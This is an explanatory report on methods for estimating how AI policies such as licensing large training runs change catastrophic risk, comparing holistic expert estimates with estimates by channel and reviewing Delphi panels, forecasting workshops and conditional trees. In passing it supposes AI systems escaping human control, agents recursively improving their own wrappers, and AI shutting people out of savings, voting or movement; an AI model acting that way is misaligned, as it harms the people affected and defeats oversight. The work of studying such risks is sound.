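# Estimating the Effect of AI Policies on Catastrophic Risk by Channel

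## One overall estimate or several partial ones

People who design AI policy often want to know how much a proposed rule would change the probability of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past cases to calculate from and turn to expert judgement. They can ask each expert for the whole effect as a single number, or they can ask how the rule would change intermediate factors, such as the pace of development, and work out the effect on risk from those answers. With either method, most published figures in this area are judgements or illustrations calibrated to look reasonable, and very few are measurements.

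One possible AI policy is a licence for large training runs, the long computations by which developers produce AI models. A company would need a government permit before starting any run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The regulator could attach conditions, such as securing the model against theft or testing it for dangerous abilities before release.

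An analyst can ask an expert directly how much this policy changes the probability of catastrophe. The expert might answer that it lowers the probability from 11 percent to 9 percent. This is a holistic estimate, a single judgement of the policy's overall effect on risk. The expert has presumably considered delay, compliance, rivals abroad and much else, but the analyst receives only the final estimate.

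The other way is to ask four smaller questions. How much would the licence slow development? How would it change the number of frontier developers, the organisations that train systems at or near the highest capability then reached? How many people would still gain access to dangerous capabilities, such as competent help with a biological weapon? And how much more, or less, would developers invest in safety? Each of these four variables is a channel, a route by which the policy affects risk, and each answer is a channel estimate. (Phrasing them as quantities that somebody could count takes some care.)

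Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. The cost of compliance might drive out smaller companies, which would leave fewer competitors and perhaps less pressure to cut corners, but also fewer independent safety teams. Access to dangerous capabilities would probably fall if the regulator insisted on good security, but developers might respond by focusing on models just below the size limit and releasing them freely. Developers might spend their safety money on better tests or on lawyers. A supporter and an opponent of the licence could agree about three of the channels and disagree only about the fourth, but their overall estimates would not show this.

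To turn channel estimates into a probability of catastrophe, the analyst needs a risk model, an explicit rule for calculating that probability from the values of the channels. Overall and partial estimates both depend on elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts or forecasters. The two approaches differ in which quantities the experts estimate and in whether the experts or the model combine the channels.

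### Hazard, and two equal answers that differ

Many risk models use a hazard, which is the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H). If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months matters only if no catastrophe occurred in the earlier ones. This correction is small at low hazards but large at 5 percent a month, where the cumulative hazard for the year is 0.6 and the probability is about 45 percent.

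Hazards are useful because, unlike probabilities, they add up across months. This makes it easy to see how a policy can affect risk in two ways at once, by changing how dangerous each month is and how many dangerous months there are.

The licence example, with invented numbers, shows how an overall estimate can hide disagreement. Without the licence, the dangerous period lasts 12 months at a hazard of 1 percent a month, so the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent. An engineer thinks the licence conditions would halve the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent but slow development, extending the dangerous period to 18 months. A lawyer expects no delay and a smaller reduction in the hazard, to 0.75 percent a month. The cumulative hazard is 0.09 in both cases, so each gives an overall estimate of about 9 percent, and an analyst who asked only for that figure would conclude that they agree.

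Suppose the regulator's backlog would stretch the period to 24 months. On the engineer's figures, the cumulative hazard returns to 0.12, so the licence doesn't reduce the risk. On the lawyer's figures, it rises to 0.18, a probability of about 16 percent, so the licence increases the risk. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their overall estimates alone, because those were identical.

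The example also assumes that every month of delay adds a month of exposure to danger, which an opponent could reject. If the delay came earlier, before systems were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it might add no exposure and leave more time for safety research. The result would then change even if both experts' channel estimates stayed the same, because the risk model would be different.

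### What two panels produced

Two recent studies report the judgements of expert panels on broad, holistic questions. Both used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses.

The smaller study comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The panel worked through three rounds in January and February 2025, and RAND published the results in March 2026. The experts judged most of the categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They rated two categories as most promising,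 incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors as least promising.

A licence for training runs fits best under restrictions on actors, so the panel appears to have rated it poorly, but it is hard to tell why. A licence could rank low because Congress would never pass it, because companies would evade it, or because even full compliance would do little to reduce the danger. The participants also thought that comprehensive federal action on catastrophic AI risk was unlikely in the next five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues accordingly point decision-makers towards measures that can proceed without the federal government. The reason for the low rank matters to someone deciding whether to campaign for a licence. If it reflects the difficulty of getting a licence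 through Congress, the licence might still reduce risk a great deal once enacted. The panel gave its answers in early 2025, and its judgement of political feasibility is likely to go out of date before the rest.

The headline results are judgments about promise, desirability and feasibility. They do not include the change in probability that a holistic estimate is supposed to provide, so they cannot be used directly to compare the benefits of different policies.

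The larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives probabilities. It was a Delphi study run from MIT with 272 experts from 37 countries, over three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. The study divided AI risk into 24 kinds, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each kind they rated, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

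The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no new AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The difference between the two results is an overall estimate of what policy, broadly understood, can do.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above that mark, though none of the 24 fell below 5 percent. The table shows four of the risks the panel rated most severe. The last column, which is not from the study, converts the panel's average probabilities into cumulative hazards and gives the percentage by which these fall.

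| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 47% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 46% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 41% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

So the panel thought sensible policy could remove about half of the danger. The absolute levels deserve some caution because, as Saeri and colleagues note, their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The differences between the rows are also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual runs from 12.0 to 21.6 percent, and only 68 panel members claimed expertise in that topic.

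The averages don't show why the mitigations would work. Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the highest risks fell furthest in percentage points: experts may find them easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or a higher number may have more room to fall. They add that they cannot distinguish between these reasons with their study design.

The experts' written comments are more informative, because several of them name channels. One expert, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, attributed much of the reduction in risk to slower AI progress and to rules that force laboratories to adopt basic internal security. Another, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power, capability thresholds and compulsory tests before deployment. A third thought that developers could ease the race among themselves fairly cheaply, for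 instance by forming a mutual insurance company and policing one another through it. At least some of the panel therefore seem to have reasoned by channel and then combined that reasoning into one number. However, the comments don't show how much of the reduction each mechanism accounts for.

The experts may also not have been judging the same policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, for fear that a more specific one (a percentage of GDP, for example) would anchor people on figures whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages, and the experts' comments support this. The expert who listed controls on computing power and compulsory tests had something quite demanding in mind. Another objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety is not run on that basis,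 and expected substantial harm to remain. The first expert's package would include a licence for training runs, but the second's quite possibly would not, so no one can extract the licence's effect from the averages.

Experts could also interpret the outcome in different ways. One read the $100 billion threshold as $20 billion a year over five years and said AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceeded it. Another calculated that a year's unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe, even in a future that went well overall. Both examples differ from the kind of event that licensing training runs is meant to prevent.

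In a comment on overreliance on AI, one panel member wondered how much of the shift between the scenarios, about five percentage points, came from a bias towards round numbers. The study cannot rule this out. Average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale for each of the 24 risks, from environmental damage to weapons. Such a narrow range is consistent with panel members applying a standard discount for "policy" regardless of the risk, but also with them really believing that moderate effort helps moderately everywhere.

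Competitive dynamics differs from the other entries in the list because racing between developers is mostly a cause of the other catastrophes, and several experts treated it that way. The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent is the experts' estimate for catastrophes that racing causes, and it does not measure how much racing itself would decrease. Adding up the rows of the table would not give a valid total, because a catastrophe that began with a rushed release could appear under two or three headings, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability.

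Peter Slattery, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that competition leaves laboratories and governments with limited incentives to slow down or to invest enough in safety. In this report's terms, he is saying that rivalry affects both speed and safety investment. This is a plausible account of the mechanism, and many of the panel would probably share it, but it is Slattery's own, and the panel did not quantify it.

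### What each approach has going for it

A holistic estimate can include considerations that nobody has modelled. For example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, notes that if one country regulates dangerous AI and others do not, the world may still be at risk, which matters for any national licence. An expert can allow for this in an overall answer without specifying how many developers would move abroad, or when. The expert can also allow for inspectors who later take jobs with companies they licensed, or for the chance that a botched licence discredits the next attempt at regulation. Holistic questions also demand less of experts, whose patience limits any elicitation. Saeri and colleagues judged that a finer breakdown of their 24 risks would have burdened the panel beyond what a three-round study could sustain.

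Splitting an estimate into parts lets other people check each one. A reader who thinks the estimated delay is too long can change that figure alone and see how the result changes. Specialists can also stay within their fields, with an economist estimating how many companies would leave the market and a biosecurity researcher estimating access to weapons knowledge. When a fact changes, such as the regulator's backlog, it is clear which number to revise.

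Estimating by channel also has drawbacks. It gives zero weight to anything missing from the risk model, however important, and a wrong rule for combining the channels can make the overall estimate wrong even when the four partial estimates are good. An estimate that is open to inspection can still be inaccurate. A body of experiments has tested whether splitting a judgement into parts improves its accuracy.

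An analyst can ask the same expert for both an overall estimate and partial ones. Suppose her channel estimates, run through the model, imply that the licence would lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent, but her overall estimate is 9 percent. The model may leave out something she has in mind, or she may never have worked through what her beliefs imply. The analyst can't tell which from the two numbers alone, but can ask her what explains the difference.

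## The four channels as questions that can be answered

Experts can estimate how much a licence would slow AI development only if they know what the analyst means by "slow". If one expert thinks it means that some milestone arrives later and another thinks it means that companies release fewer models a year, there is little point in comparing their answers. Forecasters avoid this by operationalising a question, which means rewriting it until nobody could reasonably dispute the answer when the time comes. For a channel estimate, the analyst has to choose a measurable variable, fix a date, and ask for the variable's value on that date with and without the policy.

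### What to count

Speed covers two quantities, and a policy can change one without the other. The first is the date of a milestone, such as the month in which AI first fully automates coding. The second is the length of the takeoff period, from that milestone to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A licence requirement that delays every company by a year before the coding milestone, and has no effect afterwards, changes the date but not the length of the takeoff period. If the regulator checks only systems that can already automate coding, the takeoff period gets longer and the date doesn't change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes, in a calibrated model, a takeoff period of 18 months for a laboratory that nobody slows down.

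Forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the latest large survey of experts gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires companies to deploy the technology as well as build it. That 69-year gap is far longer than most policies could plausibly delay either milestone.

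An analyst can also ask about a rate of progress. *Long list of AI questions* proposes counting how many times the computation needed for a given score halves. If a task that took eight units of computation in April 2023 later takes one, that is three halvings. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey combined better algorithms and bigger training runs in one measure, effective compute, which is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up an older model, using the algorithms of its time, to match a newer one. Doubling both the training computation and the efficiency of the algorithm counts as a fourfold increase. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.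 The measure still relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when two very different models perform equally well, and METR saw signs that some participants understood the concepts differently.

Spending is easier to observe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted how much would be spent on computation for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with the investment figures used as inputs to an explicit forecasting model. Channel estimates likewise need questions whose answers fit directly into the risk model.

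Counting frontier developers requires a rule for who is at the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compare two. An absolute rule counts models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, such as the 10^25 arithmetic operations above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. A relative rule counts models trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run so far. Extrapolating from models released between 2017 and 2023, they forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They forecast that the number of new models meeting the relative rule will stay at a median of 14 to 16 a year. The relative rule suits the racing channel better, because a company using a thousandth of the leader's computation probably puts little pressure on the leader. However, both rules count models, and one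 developer can release several.

Kumar and Manning also use the largest run's share of the year's training computation as a rough measure of concentration. At most two developers can work at that scale if the run takes half the total, and at most twenty can if it takes 5 percent. The share was 46 percent in 2020 and 15 percent in 2022, so it varies enough from year to year to hide the effect of most policies.

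The number of developers is a poor guide to how close they are to each other. Two companies a week apart may race harder than ten companies spread over three years, so the analyst should ask separately for the leader's margin, meaning the number of months the second developer needs to match the leader's result. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a question of this form about the United States' lead at the start of 2027. The forecasts range from 1.85 to 2.31 months, depending on which benchmark defines the lead. A country's lead is not the same as a company's, and an American licence could easily widen one while narrowing the other.

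For misuse, the question has to name a capability, who can obtain it, and how long after it appears at the frontier. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) includes a question about pathogens that could threaten human extinction. The answer is yes if, by 2030, at least 60 percent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists think such a pathogen is possible now or within 70 years, and at least 30 percent think somebody could make one for under $5 million. The $5 million limit is a proxy for who could make the pathogen, since a small organisation can raise that much and most individuals can't. But the question leaves out AI's contribution, so a licensing policy could work perfectly without changing the answer.

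Safety investment can mean money, a share of computing power or results. Money appears in company accounts, but how much safety work it represents depends on what the company buys. A share of computing power is closer to the research itself, but it must specify the date at which the total is measured. Gan mentions that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of today's stock equals only 1.25 percent of the stock two years later. By contrast, a constant 5 percent share of the growing stock doubles every six months.

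Results are what reduce the danger. McCaslin and colleagues ask, for example, whether researchers will have tools by 2027 that can meaningfully interpret the largest publicly deployed language models, with a panel of specialists setting the pass mark. But results depend on luck and the difficulty of the problem as well as on investment, so they are weak evidence of whether developers obeyed a rule.

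For the licence, the questions might be worded as follows. Each expert would answer every question twice, once assuming the policy is in place and once assuming it is not.

| Channel | Question |
|---|---|
| Speed | In which month will AI first fully automate coding? |
| Speed | How many months later will AI surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks? |
| Racing | How many organisations will have completed a training run within a factor of ten of the largest by January 2030? |
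| Racing | How many months will the second developer be behind the leader on an agreed test? |
| Misuse | How many months after a frontier model first gives competent help with a listed task will anyone be able to download a model that does? |
| Misuse | How many people will have unsupervised access to such a model before then? |
| Safety investment | What share of computing power will frontier developers give to safety research in 2028? |
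| Safety investment | What fraction of faults planted by outside auditors will developers find in their own models? |

### Policies that affect several channels

A law that forces developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research acts through the safety investment channel, but it may also slow development, depending on where the computing power comes from. Gan's reference laboratory gives 50 percent to capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Suppose the law raises the safety share to 15 percent. Taking the extra ten percentage points from customers reduces their service without delaying any new capabilities. Development slows if the computing power comes from capability research instead.

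Gan's model also gives the size of the delay. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so cutting the research share from 50 to 40 percent reduces the pace by a factor of √0.8, to about 89 percent of its previous level. Research capacity doubles every 12 months as the laboratory adds chips, so the total research done by month T is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. The slower laboratory reaches the original endpoint when 0.89 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1, which happens at about 19.3 months instead of 18. The law therefore lengthens the takeoff period by a little over a month, so it needs an entry under speed as well as one under safety investment.

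Developers may also label capability research as safety research. Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. If half of the ten extra percentage points went to relabeled capability work, the true safety share would rise only to 10 percent, and the delay would shrink too.

A ban on releasing model weights, the learned numbers that anyone can copy and run, creates another kind of overlap. It should delay outsiders from obtaining a dangerous capability, which affects misuse, and it might drive out developers who depend on open release, which affects racing. But the count of developers could fall even if nobody stopped training, because Kumar and Manning's data cover released models, and they point out that regulation may make companies less willing to release models it covers. To measure racing, an analyst should count training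 runs, including unreleased ones, although these are harder to observe.

Overlaps like this can make the analyst count the same benefit twice. Suppose a release ban would lower the cumulative hazard of 0.12 from the licence example by 0.02, because fewer malicious people could download a dangerous model. The misuse expert reports this reduction. The expert on developers reasons that fewer companies will publish models, so fewer malicious people will get them, and also reports a reduction of 0.02. The analyst subtracts both and gets 0.08. The estimated probability of catastrophe falls from 11.3 to 7.7 percent, but it should have fallen only to 9.5 percent.

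The error was possible because the experts in this example estimated effects on risk. If the analyst asks them only for the number of developers and the delay in months, neither can include the other's benefit in an answer. The error can still enter through the risk model if whoever sets the weight on the number of developers is thinking partly of leaks and downloads.

Channels can also affect each other. Suppose the licence drives out two of six developers, and the remaining four feel less pressure and raise their safety share from 5 to 7 percent. An expert who foresees this will answer 7 percent. If the risk model also has a rule that fewer developers means more safety research, it will add the two points again and give 9 percent. To avoid this, the analyst can ask for the safety share with the number of developers held fixed and let the rule add the effect of the exits, or ask for the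 share with that effect included and delete the rule. Either works as long as the expert knows which question she is answering.

The same applies to results and speed. In Gan's model, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. An expert who estimates how much researchers will understand about the most capable AI model has therefore already allowed for any delay, so adding further credit for extra research time would count the delay twice.

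Some effects fit no channel. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI programs that simulate the consequences of policies, sorts the ways a policy acts into 12 mechanisms. Several resemble the four channels (access and competition, for instance), but one is retaliation. Its running example is the American ban of October 2022 on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, foundries and allied countries replanned their supply, and China imposed controls of its own. The channels can capture part of such a reaction, for example as a change in how many Chinese developers reach the frontier, but they leave out a trade war in other goods or a higher chance of military conflict. The benchmark does not score the programs' predictions of mechanisms, so the list is useful as a checklist but gives no evidence about the size of each effect.

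Concentrated power is harder still, because a channel can give the wrong direction for a policy's effect on risk. A policy that leaves a single frontier developer scores well on racing, yet it gives one company, or the government that controls it, an advantage that nobody can check. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated power centralisation among the most severe risks. The analyst can add a fifth question: how much would the policy change the risk in other ways if all four channels stayed at their estimated values? The answer is still a holistic estimate, but it covers much less.

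### The workshop of 2023

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop to forecast intermediate variables given a policy. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts named developments that would lead towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the twenty or so most important ones into forecasting questions about American policies and agreements between laboratories. About 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. In its report, Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

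The workshop defined a frontier actor as one that had carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the computation used to produce the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Participants estimated the chance of there being more than ten frontier actors in 2030, both with and without restrictions on computing power. The two estimates, 51 and 68 percent, appear in a footnote without labels to show which assumes restrictions. But according to the main text, participants expected restrictions to increase the number of frontier laboratories slightly, so 68 percent must be the estimate with restrictions.

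Their explanation was that under restrictions the top laboratories can't pull far ahead in computing power. But the definition of the forefront can produce this result by itself. Suppose the leader trains with 10^27 operations and five rivals with 5 × 10^25 each, a twentieth as much. Only the leader is at the forefront. A cap of 10^26 brings the leader down to twice its rivals' level, and the count rises from one to six even though the rivals have done nothing different. The leader's smaller margin may well matter for racing, but the number of serious competitors hasn't changed.

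Another of the workshop's forecasts is hard to reconcile with these. Participants' median forecast for the number of actors at the forefront of transformative AI was four, with quartiles of two and seven. This implies at most about a 25 percent chance of more than seven actors, whereas the earlier forecasts gave a 51 percent chance of more than ten in 2030, even without restrictions. Participants may have expected the number of actors to fall before transformative AI arrived. Different people may also have answered the two questions, since each had so few forecasters.

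The participants knew that more frontier laboratories could mean a more intense race. The group that discussed the question still concluded that restrictions would probably be beneficial, because the benefit of slowing capabilities would outweigh any harm from racing. These two channels affect risk in opposite directions, but the published forecasts quantify only one of them. The report gives no estimate of the slowdown or of how much either change matters for risk, so readers can't check whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

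The software questions concerned agents, which are language models that a surrounding program, or wrapper, prompts repeatedly to pursue a goal. The first popular examples, such as Auto-GPT, had just appeared, and some participants worried that agents might improve their own wrappers, then use the better wrappers to make further improvements, in a repeating loop. One proposal was to restrict a model's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, to block calls that could start such a loop. Participants put the probability of such self-improvement at 90 percent without API restrictions and 67 percent with them. Their estimate fell to 60 percent if the government also banned the open release of models above a set level.

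Workshop participants gave API restrictions only a 7 percent chance of becoming policy by 2027. On their figures, a campaign that raised this to 17 percent would lower the probability of self-improving agents by 0.10 × 23, or 2.3 percentage points. How much this would reduce catastrophic risk depends on how likely self-improvement is to lead to catastrophe, which the workshop didn't estimate. Metaculus's report recommends the policy only to people who already consider such agents "a significant worry", and it doesn't specify how large an improvement counts as self-improvement. Participants gave just a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, so they can hardly have thought that wrapper improvements usually lead to disaster within a few years.

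### Conditional forecasts and causes

All these "with" and "without" figures are conditional probabilities, so the difference between them isn't necessarily the policy's effect. Governments tend to adopt policies for a reason, so futures with a policy also differ in other ways from futures without it. Workshop participants, for example, put the chance of American restrictions on computing power by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and at 10 percent otherwise. Futures with restrictions would therefore be more likely to include a moderate catastrophe, and simply comparing them with futures without restrictions would make the restrictions look less helpful than they are.

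The same problem affects estimates of speed. Twelve Metaculus forecasters predicted that AI capable of developing AI software would arrive in July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. This 15-month difference may not equal the delay that restrictions would cause, because fast progress may also provoke restrictions. On a related Metaculus question, 52 forecasters put the chance of American restrictions before 2050 at 30 percent if AI matches human intelligence by 2040, and at 15 percent if it doesn't. If fast progress does provoke restrictions, futures with early restrictions would tend to be ones where AI was already advancing quickly, and the restrictions themselves would cause a delay of more than 15 months. Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast because the United States did not restrict computing power in time, so the forecast's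 accuracy can't be checked.

An analyst can reduce the problem by asking experts to suppose that the licence takes effect next month because of an unrelated political bargain, and that everything else about AI is as they now believe it to be. Some experts will resist such an odd premise, but the question comes closer to what a policymaker wants to know.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to find out which questions about AI are worth asking. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of whom were worried about AI, and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening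 by a given date, such as 2030, and that would change their estimate a lot. They also gave the probability of extinction if that event happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs.

Each such interview produces a conditional tree, which is a simplified Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with a conditional probability attached to each variable. In a conditional tree, each event either happens or doesn't, and each link shows the factor by which one event makes the next more or less likely. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes. Afterwards, question writers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria.

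McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by their value of information (VOI), which is how far a forecaster should expect the answer to move her estimate of extinction. For an event c and extinction U,

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)],

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another. They divided this by the highest value possible for that forecaster, which gives the share of her uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

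One superforecaster's answers show how the score works. This forecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, and gave a 0.5 percent chance to an event in which AI systems shut many people out of their savings, elections or free movement. If that event happened, the forecaster would raise the estimate of extinction to 10 percent. Since 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, half of the 0.1 percent came from futures that include the event. The question scored 25 percent of the maximum, which is very high for this study.

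Eight superforecasters first gave snap judgements on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The team then chose a smaller set for the superforecasters and 11 concerned experts to consider more carefully. Superforecasters rated 13 interview-based questions at this stage, and nine of these scored higher than all ten popular questions taken from forecasting websites. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Differences between individual questions were not statistically significant, and several high scores came from a single person.

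Some of the questions roughly match the four channels. The table's assignment of questions to channels is an interpretation, since McCaslin and colleagues sorted them differently. The score is the average percentage of the maximum VOI, and the multiplier is the average factor by which the event would change the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

| Event | Nearest channel | Superforecasters: score and multiplier | Experts: score and multiplier |
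|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | Speed | 1.68%, × 2.5 | 0.64%, × 1.2 |
| AI arms race with no dominant party | Racing | 0.26%, × 1.0 | 0.37%, × 1.1 |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | Misuse | 1.37%, × 1.9 | 0.18%, × 0.8 |
| High AI investment with weak safety indicators | Safety investment | 0.54%, × 1.3 | 10.19%, × 4.2 |
| AI shuts many people out of finance, voting or movement | None | 3.55%, × 13.4 | 1.26%, × 1.9 |

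On these figures, racing hardly matters, which is surprising given how often experts blame it for other dangers. The wording of the racing question may be part of the reason. The question counts as true if either the American and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI, cooperate little on research and stay economically matched, or private investment is very high and no company dominates. It therefore combines spending, how closely matched the competitors are and how many there are, both between governments and between companies. The safety question combines high spending on computing power, expert pessimism about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and political neglect, so the experts' fourfold increase can't be attributed to safety investment alone.

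A deeper reason not to read the scores as effects is that McCaslin and colleagues did not limit the trees to causal links or ask interviewees about causes. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, Will Aldred, who had written the report on the Metaculus workshop, questioned the finding that experts considered extinction more than twice as likely with a serious AI warning shot as without one. He accepted that a warning shot suggests a more dangerous world, but argued that it could also reduce the risk by pushing governments and companies to act. A conditional forecast combines what an event suggests about the world with what the event causes. The same could be true of the question about restrictions on computing power, which removed only 0.13 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. If restrictions are more likely in dangerous worlds and also make those worlds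 safer, the two influences on the forecast could cancel out, and an effective policy would look uninformative.

The study also showed that such questions are demanding, as many forecasters at first contradicted themselves. If someone thinks an event is 40 percent likely, and that extinction would have a 5 percent probability if it happened, they must put the overall probability of extinction at 2 percent or more, but people often gave a lower figure. The survey software caught these mistakes and prompted forecasters to revise their answers. An analyst who collects channel estimates could use the same check.

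Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the probability of extinction under each of the 16 combinations of four events. Their answers implied an average of 0.94 percent, compared with 0.25 percent in the main survey some months before. Two people accounted for the rise, one going from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. Working through the scenarios may have changed their minds, or they may have reacted to news about AI in the meantime.

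### From intermediate goals to risk

A channel estimate covers the link from a policy to a channel. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* covered the next link, from an intermediate goal to the risk. The think tank wrote to 229 people who knew the field in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and received 107 responses. The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, cheaper malaria vaccines would be an example. Slower frontier development and better access controls would both fit this definition.

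Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals. The question made sense for the funder that commissioned the survey, but the answers can't go into a risk model. As with the RAND panel's rankings, a low rating could have several causes, and in this survey one is that the goal already has enough money. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, has a similar limitation. It found overwhelming support among 51 experts for practices such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, but support for a practice doesn't measure its effect.

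METR's 2025 pilot estimated both links, but conditioned on an AI capability instead of a policy. Its eight experts gave a median probability of 20 percent to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and its ten superforecasters gave 8 percent. The two groups nearly agreed when asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, giving 20.5 and 18 percent. They disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. This gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

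However, METR also found that acceleration changed the two groups' risk estimates by similar proportions. The groups disagreed mainly about the starting level. Experts might therefore agree more about the factor by which a change in a channel would multiply the risk than about the effect in percentage points. This is weak evidence, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

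Larger panels now regularly forecast intermediate variables. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which forecast AI research and development, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large data centres. An expert can use forecasts like these as the starting value of a channel, then add the effect of a licence.

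*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes forecasts that depend on a laboratory's decisions. AI evaluators with read-only access to the laboratory's code, training runs and research notes would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory deployed a model. A regulator would act on these forecasts without waiting for tests to reveal a dangerous capability. With this access, the evaluators could presumably also estimate how a licence condition would change the laboratory's release dates or its safety share, and repeat the estimate whenever the laboratory changed its plans.

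## Combining the channel estimates into a change in risk

Once experts have estimated what a licence would do to each channel, the analyst still has to work out what those changes mean for the probability of catastrophe. The general rule is to list every combination of values the channels might take, multiply the risk of catastrophe in each by the chance of that combination under the policy, and add up the results:

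P(catastrophe under the policy) = Σ_m P(catastrophe given m) × P(m under the policy).

Here m is one complete set of channel values, such as three developers, a takeoff period of 24 months and a safety share of 10 percent. Σ_m is the sum over all such sets. The analyst repeats the sum for the world without the policy, and the difference between the two totals is the policy's effect.

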